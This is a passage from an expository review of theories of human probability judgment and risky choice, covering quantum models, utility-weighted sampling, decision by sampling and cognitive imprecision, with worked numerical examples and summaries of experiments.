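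In the simplest version, an arrow represents what the person currently thinks, and each possible answer is a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Considering an answer turns the arrow to point in that direction, which changes the probability of the next answer. Suppose the arrow for Linda is at 80 degrees to "bank teller" and 30 degrees to "feminist", and those two directions are 50 degrees apart. The probability of "bank teller" is 3%. But if the person first thinks of Linda as a feminist (75%) and from there as a bank teller (41%), the probability of both is 31%. In the opposite order it is about 1%. The model therefore produces the conjunction fallacy without noise, a prior or a shortage of samples.

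In quantum models of judgment, the order of questions matters only when the questions are incompatible, meaning that answering one disturbs the answer to the other. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested this in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with 325 people and 12 sets of issues. Someone who answers question A twice in a row should give the same answer both times, but answering an incompatible question B in between should make the second answer to A uncertain. The results supported this prediction, though changed answers alone don't rule out the possibility that people drew new samples after the interruption.

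The quantum sequential sampler, proposed by Huang, Busemeyer, Ebelt and Pothos, combines quantum probabilities with a sampling process that turns them into reported numbers. Besides order effects, it addresses a finding that conflicts with both models above. Huang and others have found, as Castillo and colleagues note, that people's judgments of an event and its opposite can add up to more than 100%. Those models predict that the two judgments add up to 100% on average, one because misreadings are symmetrical and the other because it adds equal numbers of imaginary cases, and many earlier experiments found that they do. Quantum probabilities of an event and its opposite also add up to 100%, so the excess must come from the step that produces the reported number.

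A small change to the Bayesian sampler would also produce an excess. If people add two imaginary cases in favour of whatever the question mentions and only one against it, the two judgments add up to 112.5% with five samples. Order effects are harder for the basic sampler to explain because it treats each question separately, but Zhu and colleagues expect them to appear if people reuse samples or start each search where the last one ended. An earlier comparison by Costello and Watts, however, found that misreading fitted several of the leftover sums better than a quantum model did. The Bayesian sampler predicts the same averages as the misreading account for some of those sums, so it shares that advantage over the older quantum model, though not necessarily over the quantum sequential sampler.

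## Risky choice when extreme outcomes come to mind first

If riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the catastrophe at least once. Imagining extreme outcomes more often, as Vul and colleagues suggested, would reduce this problem.

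In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu worked out how much more often than their probabilities imply a mind with little time should imagine extreme outcomes. They call this strategy utility-weighted sampling and argue that it explains several of the best-known departures from expected-utility theory.

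### Importance sampling

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average wealth in a town where 990 people have €10,000 each and 10 people have €10 million each. A random sample of 20 people will miss all the millionaires about 82% of the time. It is better to interview ten millionaires and ten other people, then correct for the imbalance. Millionaires are 1% of the town but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average is €109,900, the same as the town's true average.

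Statisticians call this importance sampling. If outcomes have probabilities *p* but come to mind with frequencies *q*, the estimate of an option's expected utility is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

The best *q* is the one that makes the estimate most accurate. With *s* samples, the variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)}\,\big(u(o)-\bar u\big)^2$$

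where *ū* is the option's expected utility. The frequencies *q* must add up to 1, so imagining one outcome more often means imagining another less. The variance is lowest when a small increase in *q* would help equally for every outcome, which happens when *p*²(*u* − *ū*)²/*q*² is the same for all of them. It follows that

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\big|u(o)-\bar u\big|$$

An outcome should therefore come to mind in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average. But the average is what the person is trying to estimate, so Lieder and colleagues suppose that people substitute the average from similar past decisions, or zero if they have none.

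When a person chooses between two options, the rule is simpler and depends on the difference in their utilities, Δ*u*. If neither option looks better in advance, *q* is proportional to *p* × |Δ*u*|. The weight *p*/*q* is then proportional to 1/|Δ*u*|, so multiplying it by Δ*u* leaves only a plus or minus sign. The person can therefore imagine a few cases, count how many favour each option and choose the one with more. The size of the difference affects only how often a case comes to mind.

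### A 1% chance of 100 against a sure 1

A person can choose between €1 for certain and a 1% chance of winning €100. Compared with taking the €1, the gamble leaves the person €99 better off with probability 0.01 and €1 worse off with probability 0.99. If utility is proportional to money, winning and losing each come to mind half the time, because 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1.

The weights are 0.02 for a win and 1.98 for a loss, but they can only rebalance outcomes the person has imagined. With one sample, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the person estimates the gamble's advantage at either +€99 or −€1. These estimates average +€49, although the true advantage is zero. With two samples, the person imagines two wins a quarter of the time and two losses a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, they imagine one of each, and the estimate is exactly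 zero.

| Outcomes imagined | Average estimate of the gamble's advantage | Chance of choosing the gamble | Chance of choosing it if outcomes come to mind in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €49 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | €24.50 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | €3.40 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | €0.40 | 50% | 10% |

The method overvalues the gamble badly when samples are few, but it correctly favours neither option, since the two are equally good. If one option is better, the count tends to favour it. In another of the paper's examples, a person chooses between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth $9 on average. Winning comes to mind 84% of the time, so a person who imagines two outcomes chooses the gamble 84% of the time.

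### Noise and the fourfold pattern

People mostly prefer a 1% chance of a prize to its average payoff, but usually take the average payoff over a 99% chance of the same prize, in line with the fourfold pattern. Counting imagined cases can't explain this by itself, because most cases favour an option only when it has the higher expected utility.

Lieder and colleagues therefore assume that the brain scales each amount to the range of possible outcomes and represents it with a random error. They estimate the error's standard deviation at 17% of that range, which is €17 in the example. The error almost never turns a gain of €99 into an apparent loss, but it makes a loss of €1 look like a gain 48% of the time. Almost half of the imagined losses therefore count in favour of the gamble, so a sample has a 74% chance of favouring the gamble.

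For a 99% chance of €100 against a sure €99, the small difference is the €1 gain from winning, so the noise mostly counts against the gamble. With losses, both effects reverse. All four parts of the pattern come from computational noise combined with the habit of imagining extreme outcomes. If people imagined outcomes at their true frequencies, the noise alone would not produce the pattern.

The calculation also implies that imagining more outcomes makes a person more risk-seeking here, although the gamble is no better than the sure euro. If each sample favours the gamble 74% of the time, a person who imagines ten outcomes chooses it 94% of the time. Lieder and colleagues point out this prediction and suggest testing it.

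However, their worked example assumes that noise leaves the frequencies of imagined outcomes unchanged on average. That assumption fails if the same noise affects the distances that determine what comes to mind. A distance can't be negative, so errors make a tiny difference look larger far more often than smaller. With the same amount of noise, winning would come to mind about 14% of the time instead of 50%, and each sample would favour the gamble only about 55% of the time. The predicted preference is still in the correct direction, but a person would need many samples to reach the 78% that Tversky and Kahneman observed for gambles of this kind.

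Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, raise a different objection. The formula for *q* minimises variance, but the error of an estimate also includes its bias. Variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*s* and squared bias in proportion to 1/*s*², so it is safe to ignore the bias only when there are many samples. The theory is meant for people who have time for very few. Their alternative, slightly rearranged, is

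$$q(o) \propto p(o)\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{d}{\sqrt{s}}}, \qquad d = \big|u(o)-\bar u\big|$$

With few samples, this version brings ordinary outcomes to mind more often than the original rule does, and the two rules converge as the number of samples grows. With two samples and the curved utility function from prospect theory, it reproduces the fourfold pattern without noise. But its predictions depend on the units of utility. With one sample and amounts in euros, winning comes to mind 42% of the time in the 1% example. Scaling the same amounts to a range of 1 lowers this to 12%. The best way of thinking should not depend on the units, so the formula is at best an approximation.

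### The Allais paradox

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that expected-utility theory can't accommodate. A version with dollars goes as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing | $2,400 for certain |
| Second choice | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |

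The second choice is the same as the first, except that both options lose a 66% chance of $2,400. Removing the same thing from both shouldn't change which is better, but it changes which one most people choose. When Kahneman and Tversky asked these questions in the 1970s, 82% of people took the certain $2,400 in the first choice, and 83% took the chance of $2,500 in the second.

According to Lieder and colleagues, people in the first choice think too often of ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400. This event has a probability of 1% but makes up 42% of the imagined cases. In the other 58%, Option 1 pays $100 more, so the count should still favour Option 1. Noise again shifts the result towards the certain $2,400, because the $100 difference is small compared with the range of outcomes and noise reverses its sign about two times in five. The simulated choices only slightly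 favour the options people tend to choose. The model takes the certain $2,400 in 56% of first choices and the chance of $2,500 in 50.4% of second choices. Lieder and colleagues attribute the small effect mostly to the ten samples they assumed.

Random error might explain part of the paradox without any special way of imagining outcomes. Economists have mostly studied this possibility with a related pattern, the common-ratio effect. Someone chooses between a sure amount and a larger, riskier one, then chooses again after both probabilities have been divided by the same number, say four. Expected-utility theory implies the same preference both times. But dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, while the noise may stay the same size. If 80% of first choices favour the sure amount, normally distributed noise would mean that only 58% of second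 choices favour the smaller amount, with no change in preference.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recommends a stricter test that noise of this kind can't produce a positive result on. The effect counts only if most choices favour the safer option in the first pair and most favour the riskier one in the second. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% meet this standard and 7% show the reverse pattern. So noise doesn't explain the effect in these experiments, although researchers may have picked amounts that tend to produce it. In newer data from Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, who used a wider range of amounts, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases. McGranaghan and colleagues had found no systematic effect when they asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. Echenique and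 Tserenjigmid reply that noise can bias that method too.

With the settings that produce the Allais paradox, utility-weighted sampling fails to reproduce the common-ratio effects that Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 1989. With these settings, it predicts that people always choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Lieder and colleagues conclude that people also distort stated probabilities in a way that does not depend on how extreme the outcome is.

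### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite inconsistency is rare.

Utility-weighted sampling explains this by proposing that people make different comparisons when they price gambles and when they choose between them. For example, an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2 have the same average payoff. When pricing a gamble, a person compares each outcome with zero, so winning comes to mind too often, which inflates the price more for the gamble with the larger prize. Without noise, the person would never think of winning nothing and would price the gambles at $1 and $2. When choosing, the person compares the two gambles case by case, and the cases that favour each gamble come to mind equally often.

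In the simulation, the model priced the riskier gamble higher 67% of the time but chose the safer one 49% of the time. It was inconsistent in 42% of cases, compared with almost 50% for people. But a third of its inconsistencies were in the direction that is rare in people.

Random error might also produce these reversals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual test, which compares how often the two kinds of reversal occur. The difference between their rates equals the share of people who choose the safer gamble minus the share who price it higher. Noise can create a difference if it affects prices more than choices. If 80% choose the safer gamble but noisier pricing means only 60% price it higher, the usual reversals will be 20 percentage points more common than the opposite kind. But symmetrical noise around a single preference shouldn't make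 most people choose one gamble and most people price the other higher.

### Remembering the best and the worst

If extreme outcomes come to mind too often, people should overestimate how common they are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (rank correlation .46). Participants' estimates were about 160 times too high for murder and ten times too high for suicide, but 52% too low for moving home.

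This is weak evidence because the more extreme events were also rarer (correlation −.67). Misread memories, imaginary cases and lapses of attention all raise judgments of rare events, whether or not the events are extreme.

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, avoided this problem by making extreme and ordinary outcomes equally common. People chose repeatedly between pictures of doors and learned the outcomes from experience. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal chances. A second pair of doors had the same amounts as losses. The extreme outcomes of the risky doors came to mind first for most people, who also tended to overestimate how often they occurred. Symmetrical misreading, equal numbers of imaginary cases and random lapses can't explain this overestimation, because they all leave the average judgment of a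 50% event at 50%.

Choices followed the same pattern. In the last part of the experiment, people took the risky door in 45% of choices between gains and 35% of choices between losses. In a second experiment, with 40 points added to every outcome, these figures were 55% and 14%. People whose memories were more biased also made more biased choices. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports a preregistered experiment with 277 people in which the effect was still present up to seven days after learning.

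Utility-weighted sampling explains these results by how far each outcome is from the average. When gains and losses are mixed, the average is near zero, so winning 40 is extreme and winning nothing is not. If all the choices were between gains, the average would be 20 and both outcomes would be equally far from it, so the model predicts that people would not overweight the larger gain.

### Is distance from the average what matters?

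Other theories say that only the best and worst outcomes are special. In the doors experiment, those outcomes were also the furthest from the average, so Holwerda and Newell (2020) tried to separate the two ideas in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*

In their first experiment, 210 students chose between a safe 50 points and an even chance of 10 or 90. The researchers mixed in other options that paid either low or high amounts, to shift the average. In the stronger version, the average was roughly 30 in one condition and 70 in the other. By the formula for *q*, the 90 should make up about three quarters of the imagined outcomes when the average is 30 and a quarter when it is 70, so people should gamble more when the average is low. If anything, they gambled slightly less, though the difference may have been due to chance.

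In the second experiment, 130 students chose between a safe 75 points and a gamble. The narrow gamble gave 70 or 80 points and the wide one gave 60 or 90. There was also a matching set of low amounts. Another option could give 0 or 100, so none of these outcomes was the best or worst. If people imagine outcomes in proportion to their distance from the average of 50, the better outcome should make up 60% of the imagined cases for the narrow gamble (distances of 20 and 30) and 80% for the wide one (10 and 40). The students took more risks with high amounts than with low ones, which counts against the idea that only the best and worst outcomes matter. But contrary to the prediction, this difference was no larger for the wide gambles.

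In both experiments, the outcome further from the centre tended to come to mind first. The theory therefore fits the memory results better than the choices, and biased memory may not drive the choices. In *Living near the edge*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018) propose a compromise in which the extreme outcomes and their close neighbours both have extra influence.

### Described and experienced gambles

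People often give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the probabilities, and too little when they learn them from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. It arises partly because small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who tries an option ten times, for example, has about a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 5% probability on each try.

People can make different risky choices depending on whether they read about the outcomes or learn them from experience, even when no outcome is rare. They normally take fewer risks with gains than with losses when the outcomes are described. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports two experiments with even chances in which people who had learned the outcomes from experience took more risks with gains than with losses. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2016), in *The role of memory in distinguishing risky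 decisions from experience and description*, link this difference to memory for big wins and losses.

Under utility-weighted sampling, people choose differently between described and experienced gambles partly because they never saw or have forgotten rare events, and partly because they compare different things. They imagine the cases in which two described gambles differ most, but they recall the outcomes of each experienced gamble separately, and those furthest from the average come to mind most easily. Lieder and colleagues propose that people gradually learn to recall extreme outcomes more easily because surprising outcomes leave stronger memories.

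Two studies give only partial support for the description-experience gap, because people who sampled the outcomes still overweighted rare ones, though less than people who read the probabilities. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, the two groups did not differ reliably for probabilities between 20% and 80%. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* reports that people treated a 2.5% chance as if it were 16% when they read it and as if it were 9% to 11% after sampling.

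When an outcome is both rare and extreme, its rarity reduces the weight people give it, while its extremity increases that weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that these effects add together and that the effect of rarity was much larger. People still gave rare extreme outcomes too little weight, though they underweighted them less than other rare outcomes. If people oversampled rare disasters to protect themselves, we would not expect them to underweight these outcomes after learning from experience.

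### How well the model predicts choices

Lieder and colleagues also tested their model on data from a contest organised by Ido Erev and others at the Technion in Israel. Researchers in the contest fitted models to one set of choices and used them to predict another. For described gambles, the best settings were ten samples, noise of 17% and random choices on 7% of trials. The table shows how well the models predicted the 60 new problems.

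| Model | Mean squared error | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | 0.027 | .88 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.084 | .86 |
| Priority heuristic, which compares reasons in a fixed order | 0.144 | .65 |
| Prospect theory with noise and rescaled amounts | 0.012 | .92 |
| The winning regression model | 0.013 | .92 |

In prospect theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities, but the theory doesn't specify what computation produces the distortion. The version without noise predicts that everyone makes the same choice, so it is bound to predict choice frequencies badly. But it predicted the majority's preference more often than utility-weighted sampling did (93% of problems against 87%). With noise added, prospect theory scores best on both measures in the table.

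For experienced gambles, the learning version of the model correctly predicted the majority's preference in 90% of problems. Its mean squared error was 0.012, about twice that of a later model in which people recall similar past cases. The predicted difference between choices about experienced and described gambles was in the right direction in 95% of problems, which is impressive for a theory that attributes both kinds of choices to the same kind of sampling.

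One weakness is the model's fitted settings. The number of samples ranged from one to ten across data sets, and in one set of experiments on learned gambles, the learning version treated 64% of choices as random. Lieder and colleagues accept that without a separate measure of how long a sample takes, they can show only that the biases could be an efficient use of limited time. It is also odd that people would sample when they could multiply a stated amount by a stated probability. Lieder and colleagues reply that such problems are rare outside the laboratory, so people may reuse a method that suits ordinary decisions.

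### Valuing amounts by their rank

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling, a theory that gives memory a different role. In this theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with a few others that they remember or see around them, rather than on a fixed scale. Its value is the share of those amounts that it exceeds.

Suppose someone remembers the amounts €1, €2, €3, €5, €8, €12, €20, €50, €100 and €400, and values a prize by the share of them it exceeds. A prize of €10 exceeds five of the ten, €60 exceeds eight and €110 exceeds nine. Going from €10 to €60 therefore raises the value by 0.3, while going from €60 to €110 raises it by only 0.1. Small amounts are more common in everyday life than large ones, so value should rise ever more slowly with money, much as economists usually assume. Stewart and colleagues supported this with records of payments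 into and out of bank accounts. They applied the same idea to probabilities, proposing that people judge these by rank too.

This theory implies that changing the amounts people encounter should change how they value money. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris tested this in 2015 by varying the amounts and probabilities in sets of gambles. The utility curves they estimated from people's choices changed shape as predicted, which seemed to show that people have no stable attitude to risk.

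In 2019, Despoina Alempaki, Stewart and other economists and psychologists re-examined the finding. They replicated it several times, but it also appeared in experiments designed so that decision by sampling predicted no change. When they compared choices directly, without estimating utility curves, they found no sign of the effect. Their simulations suggested that the changing curves could come from fitting a slightly wrong model of choice to different sets of gambles. The finding therefore no longer supports decision by sampling, though this doesn't show that the theory is false.

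Rank might still explain the puzzling result in Holwerda and Newell's first experiment. The safe 50 points ranked close to the 90 when most of the other amounts were low, and close to the 10 when most were high. People who judge by rank should therefore gamble more when most of the other amounts are high, and Holwerda and Newell found a small difference in that direction. They mention this possibility but point out that the stronger manipulation of the average should have outweighed it.

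### What time pressure should do

If people draw fewer samples under time pressure, decision by sampling predicts noisier choices. An amount that outranks 80% of remembered amounts has a 0.8 probability of outranking each sampled amount, however many the person draws. With fewer comparisons, its apparent value varies more from one occasion to the next, but the average stays the same.

Utility-weighted sampling makes different predictions about how time pressure affects prices and choices. In the 1% gamble example, the average estimate of the gamble's advantage falls from €49 with one sample to €0.40 with ten, so hurried people should overprice long shots more. But with noise, people who choose between a gamble and its average payoff become more biased as they imagine more outcomes, so hurrying should weaken the fourfold pattern. Lieder and colleagues state this second prediction in an appendix,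 but in their main text they expect time pressure to make attitudes to gains and losses more inconsistent. Researchers would have to settle which prediction the theory makes before testing it. In the version by Nobandegani and colleagues, time pressure also changes which outcomes come to mind, with less emphasis on the extremes.

Lieder and colleagues listed the effect of time pressure among the tests still to be done. In the closest evidence, a 2015 experiment on learned gambles by Madan, Spetch and Ludvig, people took more risks under greater time pressure, whatever the value of the outcomes. If time pressure had strengthened the influence of extreme outcomes, people should have taken more risks with high amounts and fewer with low ones.

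## Risk attitudes from imprecise perception of numbers

Utility-weighted sampling produces the fourfold pattern only if we also assume that people represent amounts of money with random error. Another theory treats that error as the main cause of risk attitudes. It holds that people perceive amounts imprecisely and sensibly correct for this, and that the correction makes them look cautious even if they only want the most money on average. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) develops this theory for choices between a sure amount and a chance of a larger one.

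### Caution over five cents

In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, people could pay five cents for an even chance of winning a larger amount. One participant accepted the bet about half the time when the prize was 10.7 cents, which is 7% more than the 10 cents that would make the bet fair.

Expected-utility theory has trouble explaining caution over such small sums. A utility curve is almost straight over a few cents unless it bends very sharply, and a curve that bends sharply enough to explain this participant's choices implies absurd caution over larger sums. With a standard exponential curve, for example, the participant would prefer 30 cents for certain to an even chance of a million dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin published a general form of this argument in 2000. Prospect theory avoids the problem by assuming that people value gains and losses separately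 from their total wealth, but Khaw and colleagues ask why people would have preferences that cost them money.

### From a rough impression to an estimate

The theory assumes that people read the offer correctly but judge it by a rough sense of size, like the one that lets them guess how many dots are on a screen without counting. With dots, the difference people need to tell two numbers apart grows roughly in proportion to the numbers. Something similar happens with written numbers. In a 2002 study of price estimates by Stanislas Dehaene and Frederico Marques, the spread of the estimates grew in proportion to the price. People can still do exact arithmetic when they see the need for it, and they can tell that $22 is more than $20 without estimating.

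In the model, an amount *X* leaves an impression equal to log *X* plus a random error with standard deviation ν. On a logarithmic scale, $10 is as far from $20 as $20 is from $40. The person also has a prior belief about which amounts are likely, a bell curve on the same scale with standard deviation σ around a typical amount *m*. Combining the two pulls the estimate towards *m*:

$$\text{median estimate} = m\left(\frac{X}{m}\right)^{B}, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

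This leaves out a factor that is the same for every amount and so doesn't affect the choice. If the impressions are exact, *B* is 1 and there is no pull. If ν is half of σ, *B* is 0.8. In that case, if the typical amount is $20, an amount of $10 seems like about $11.50 and $40 seems like about $34.80. The pull is sensible because, when most amounts are near $20, an impression of $80 is more often too high than too low.

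The correction also shrinks the ratio between any two amounts. The person takes a chance *p* of winning *X* over a sure amount *C* if *p* times the estimate of *X* exceeds the estimate of *C*. This happens half the time when *p*(*X*/*C*)ᴮ = 1, so the indifference point is

$$\frac{X}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/B}$$

With a 58% chance of winning, a risk-neutral person needs the prize to be 1/0.58 = 1.72 times the sure amount. A person with *B* = 0.8 needs a ratio of 1.72 to the power 1.25, or about 1.98. To give up a sure $10, they want a prize of $19.76, while a risk-neutral person wants $17.24. To give up $20, they want a prize twice as large, so they are just as cautious when the stakes are small.

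The coding error ν therefore determines both how cautious people are and how erratically they choose. The table assumes a sure $10, a 58% chance of winning and σ = 0.35, a value Khaw and colleagues use for illustration.

| Coding error ν | *B* | Prize needed to match $10 | Chance of taking the gamble at the fair prize of $17.24 | Chance of taking it at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0875 | 0.94 | $17.84 | 39% | almost 100% |
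| 0.175 | 0.80 | $19.76 | 29% | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | $29.73 | 14% | 73% |

This is computational noise because the error occurs before the person compares the options. Symmetrical response noise would make choices more erratic but leave the indifference point at $17.24.

The result depends on Khaw and colleagues' assumption that people have the same prior for the prize as for the sure amount. In their experiment, however, the prize was never smaller than the sure amount and was typically about twice as large. Someone who had learned this would pull the two estimates towards different typical values. With *B* = 0.8, the indifference ratio would then be about 1.66, slightly below the fair ratio of 1.72, so the person would look mildly risk-seeking. The theory therefore works only if people bring a general expectation about money into the laboratory and learn little about the prizes there.

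### Twenty students and a 58% chance

Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, each of whom made several hundred choices. The sure amount took one of six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble always gave a 58% chance of winning one to four times that amount. The researchers avoided round numbers to discourage exact calculation. They repeated each choice several times in random order to see how often each person accepted the same offer.

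As predicted, the chance of accepting depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The same curve fitted small and large amounts, except that the students responded less strongly to the prize when the sure amount was $31.40. For 19 of the 20 students, the evidence favoured one curve for all amounts over a separate curve for each. The model also fitted much better than expected-utility models with noise of the same size at all stakes.

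That comparison rules out only one kind of random error. A person with a stable dislike of risk, whose errors grow in proportion to the amounts, would produce the same curve. Better evidence for the theory is that students whose choices were more erratic also tended to be more cautious. We would have no reason to expect this if risk attitudes and noise had separate causes. Garcia and colleagues found the same link when they repeated the experiment in 2018. They also found that people who were less precise at comparing numbers of objects were more erratic and more cautious with gambles.

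The same link could arise more simply if everyone leans slightly towards the sure amount when in doubt. A slightly larger prize is enough to overcome this leaning when a person's choices respond strongly to the prize, but it takes a much larger one when they respond weakly, as they would in people with a poor sense of number. Judged by their indifference points, these people would then look more averse to risk.

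The theory also predicts that distraction makes people more cautious, because it increases the coding error. Several studies have found this when people had to remember letters or numbers while choosing. In a 2018 study by Sebastian Olschewski and colleagues, however, the extra task mainly made choices more random, and the increase in caution was small enough to be due to chance. Khaw and colleagues object that this study measured caution with a model that fits their own data poorly.

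### Losses and probabilities

With losses, the same correction encourages risk-taking. People underestimate how much larger the possible loss is than the sure loss, so a person with *B* = 0.8 will accept a 58% chance of losing up to 1.98 times the sure loss.

This could explain why people reverse their choices when the same outcomes are described differently. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between a further $500 and an even chance of a further $1,000. Someone else receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choose between $1,500 for certain and equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people take the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second. In the model, people estimate each stated amount before combining it with the money they received, so they shrink a gain in the first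 problem and a loss in the second.

The model produces the whole fourfold pattern only if people also perceive probabilities imprecisely. Khaw and colleagues suppose that people represent the odds on a logarithmic scale and pull them towards typical odds. If typical odds are even and this pull multiplies the log odds by 0.7, people treat a 5% chance as 11% and a 95% chance as 89%. If they perceived amounts accurately, they would value these chances of winning $100 at $11 and $89, while Tversky and Kahneman's students gave median values of $14 and $78. The students also valued an even chance of $100 at only $36, which occasional lapses could not explain. Imprecise perception of amounts can explain it if *B* is about 0.68.

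But people don't always pull probabilities towards the middle. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021) analysed data from 11 people who watched coloured rings come out of a box and kept estimating the proportion of green ones. Each person saw 10,000 draws, and the true proportion changed from time to time. The median estimates across the group were close to correct, but they hid opposite biases, with some people's estimates too close to 50% and others' too far from it. Shrinking towards a prior in the middle of the scale explains only the first group. However, this task differs from reading a stated probability.

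Risk attitudes may also depend on how people are asked to respond. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people how much they would pay for a gamble instead of having them choose. The size of the prize then affected how cautious people were, and even whether they were cautious or risk-seeking. Their model explains why stakes should matter more when people name a price than when they choose.

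### Does precision adapt to the range?

According to theories of efficient coding, the brain has limited capacity for telling values apart and concentrates it on the values it expects. People should then make finer distinctions when the amounts in an experiment run from $15 to $25 than when they run from $5 to $100. If the coding error were a fixed feature of the brain, it would be the same for both ranges.

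Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin (2022) tested this with choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger one. They drew the amounts from a wide range in one condition and a narrow range in another. People's choices responded more sharply to the amounts when the range was narrow. People could also tell closer numbers apart in the narrow range when they only had to say which of two numbers was larger, and misread digits would not easily explain this.

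In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) measured how fast the error grows with the range of possible numbers. In their first experiment, 36 people saw a cloud of dots for half a second and estimated how many there were. The researchers told them in advance whether the range was 50 to 70, 40 to 80 or 30 to 90. When there were exactly 60 dots, the standard deviation of the estimates was 4.2 with the narrowest range, 6.8 with the middle one and 8.4 with the widest.

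Part of this increase could come from people using what they know about the range. Someone who knows that the answer lies between 50 and 70 will shift a vague impression towards 60, which makes the answers less variable even if the impression is no more precise. The response slider also covered only the possible answers. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford allowed for both and still found that a model with a fixed coding error fitted clearly worse.

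Their second experiment avoids the problem, because pulling two impressions towards the same value doesn't change which is larger. People saw five red and five blue numbers in alternation and chose the colour with the higher average. When the numbers ranged from 35 to 65, people chose red 90% of the time if its average was 7 higher. When the numbers ranged from 10 to 90, red's average had to be about 12.6 higher for people to choose it as often.

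In both experiments, the error grew more slowly than the range. It was roughly proportional to the square root of the range when people estimated dots, and to the range raised to the power ¾ when they compared averages. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford derive both powers from a trade-off like the one in the stopping rules described earlier. Suppose the brain collects *n* noisy signals about a number, each at a cost λ. One signal has to cover the whole range *w*, so its error is proportional to *w*, and averaging *n* signals reduces the squared error to *w*²/*n*. If squared errors reduce the reward, as they did in the dot task, the brain should minimise

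$$\frac{w^2}{n} + \lambda n$$

The best *n* is proportional to *w*. The squared error is also proportional to *w*, so the error grows with the square root of the range. In the comparison task, an imprecise impression usually causes a mistake only when the two averages are close, which is less common with a wide range, so the first term becomes *w*/*n*. The best *n* then grows with the square root of *w*, and the error grows with *w* to the power ¾.

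In this version of the theory, people take more signals when precision is worth more. This brings it closer to limited computation than the original model, which takes the coding error as given. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford also reanalysed Frydman and Jin's choices between gambles and sure amounts. A power of ¾ again fitted better than ½ or 1, and the best-fitting value was 0.68.

The evidence for the exact powers is weaker than the evidence that precision adapts. The comparison and gambling tasks each had only two ranges, so a mixture of a fixed error and an error proportional to the range can fit the data as well as any power between 0 and 1. Mentally averaging five numbers could produce the proportional part, since ignoring one of them changes the average more when the numbers are far apart. The dot task is more convincing because it had three ranges and its variances did not fit such a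 mixture. The dot and comparison tasks also differed in format as well as reward, since the comparison task used numerals.

Adaptation affects risk attitudes in a way that these tests do not settle. Suppose *B* is 0.8 and the spread of the amounts on the logarithmic scale then doubles. For a 58% chance of winning, the model gives the following:

| How the coding error grows | Coding error | *B* | Prize needed, as a multiple of the sure amount |
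|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | unchanged | 0.94 | 1.78 |
| With the spread to the power ¾ | 1.7 times as large | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| In proportion to the spread | twice as large | 0.80 | 1.98 |

If the error grows in proportion to the range of amounts, a wider range makes people more erratic but doesn't change how cautious they are. If the error grows more slowly than the range, a wider range makes them more erratic and slightly less cautious. The reanalysis of Frydman and Jin's data measured how sharply people responded to the amounts and allowed for a small bias towards the sure option, so it tested the prediction that people become more erratic but not the predictions about caution.

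### When noise looks like a preference

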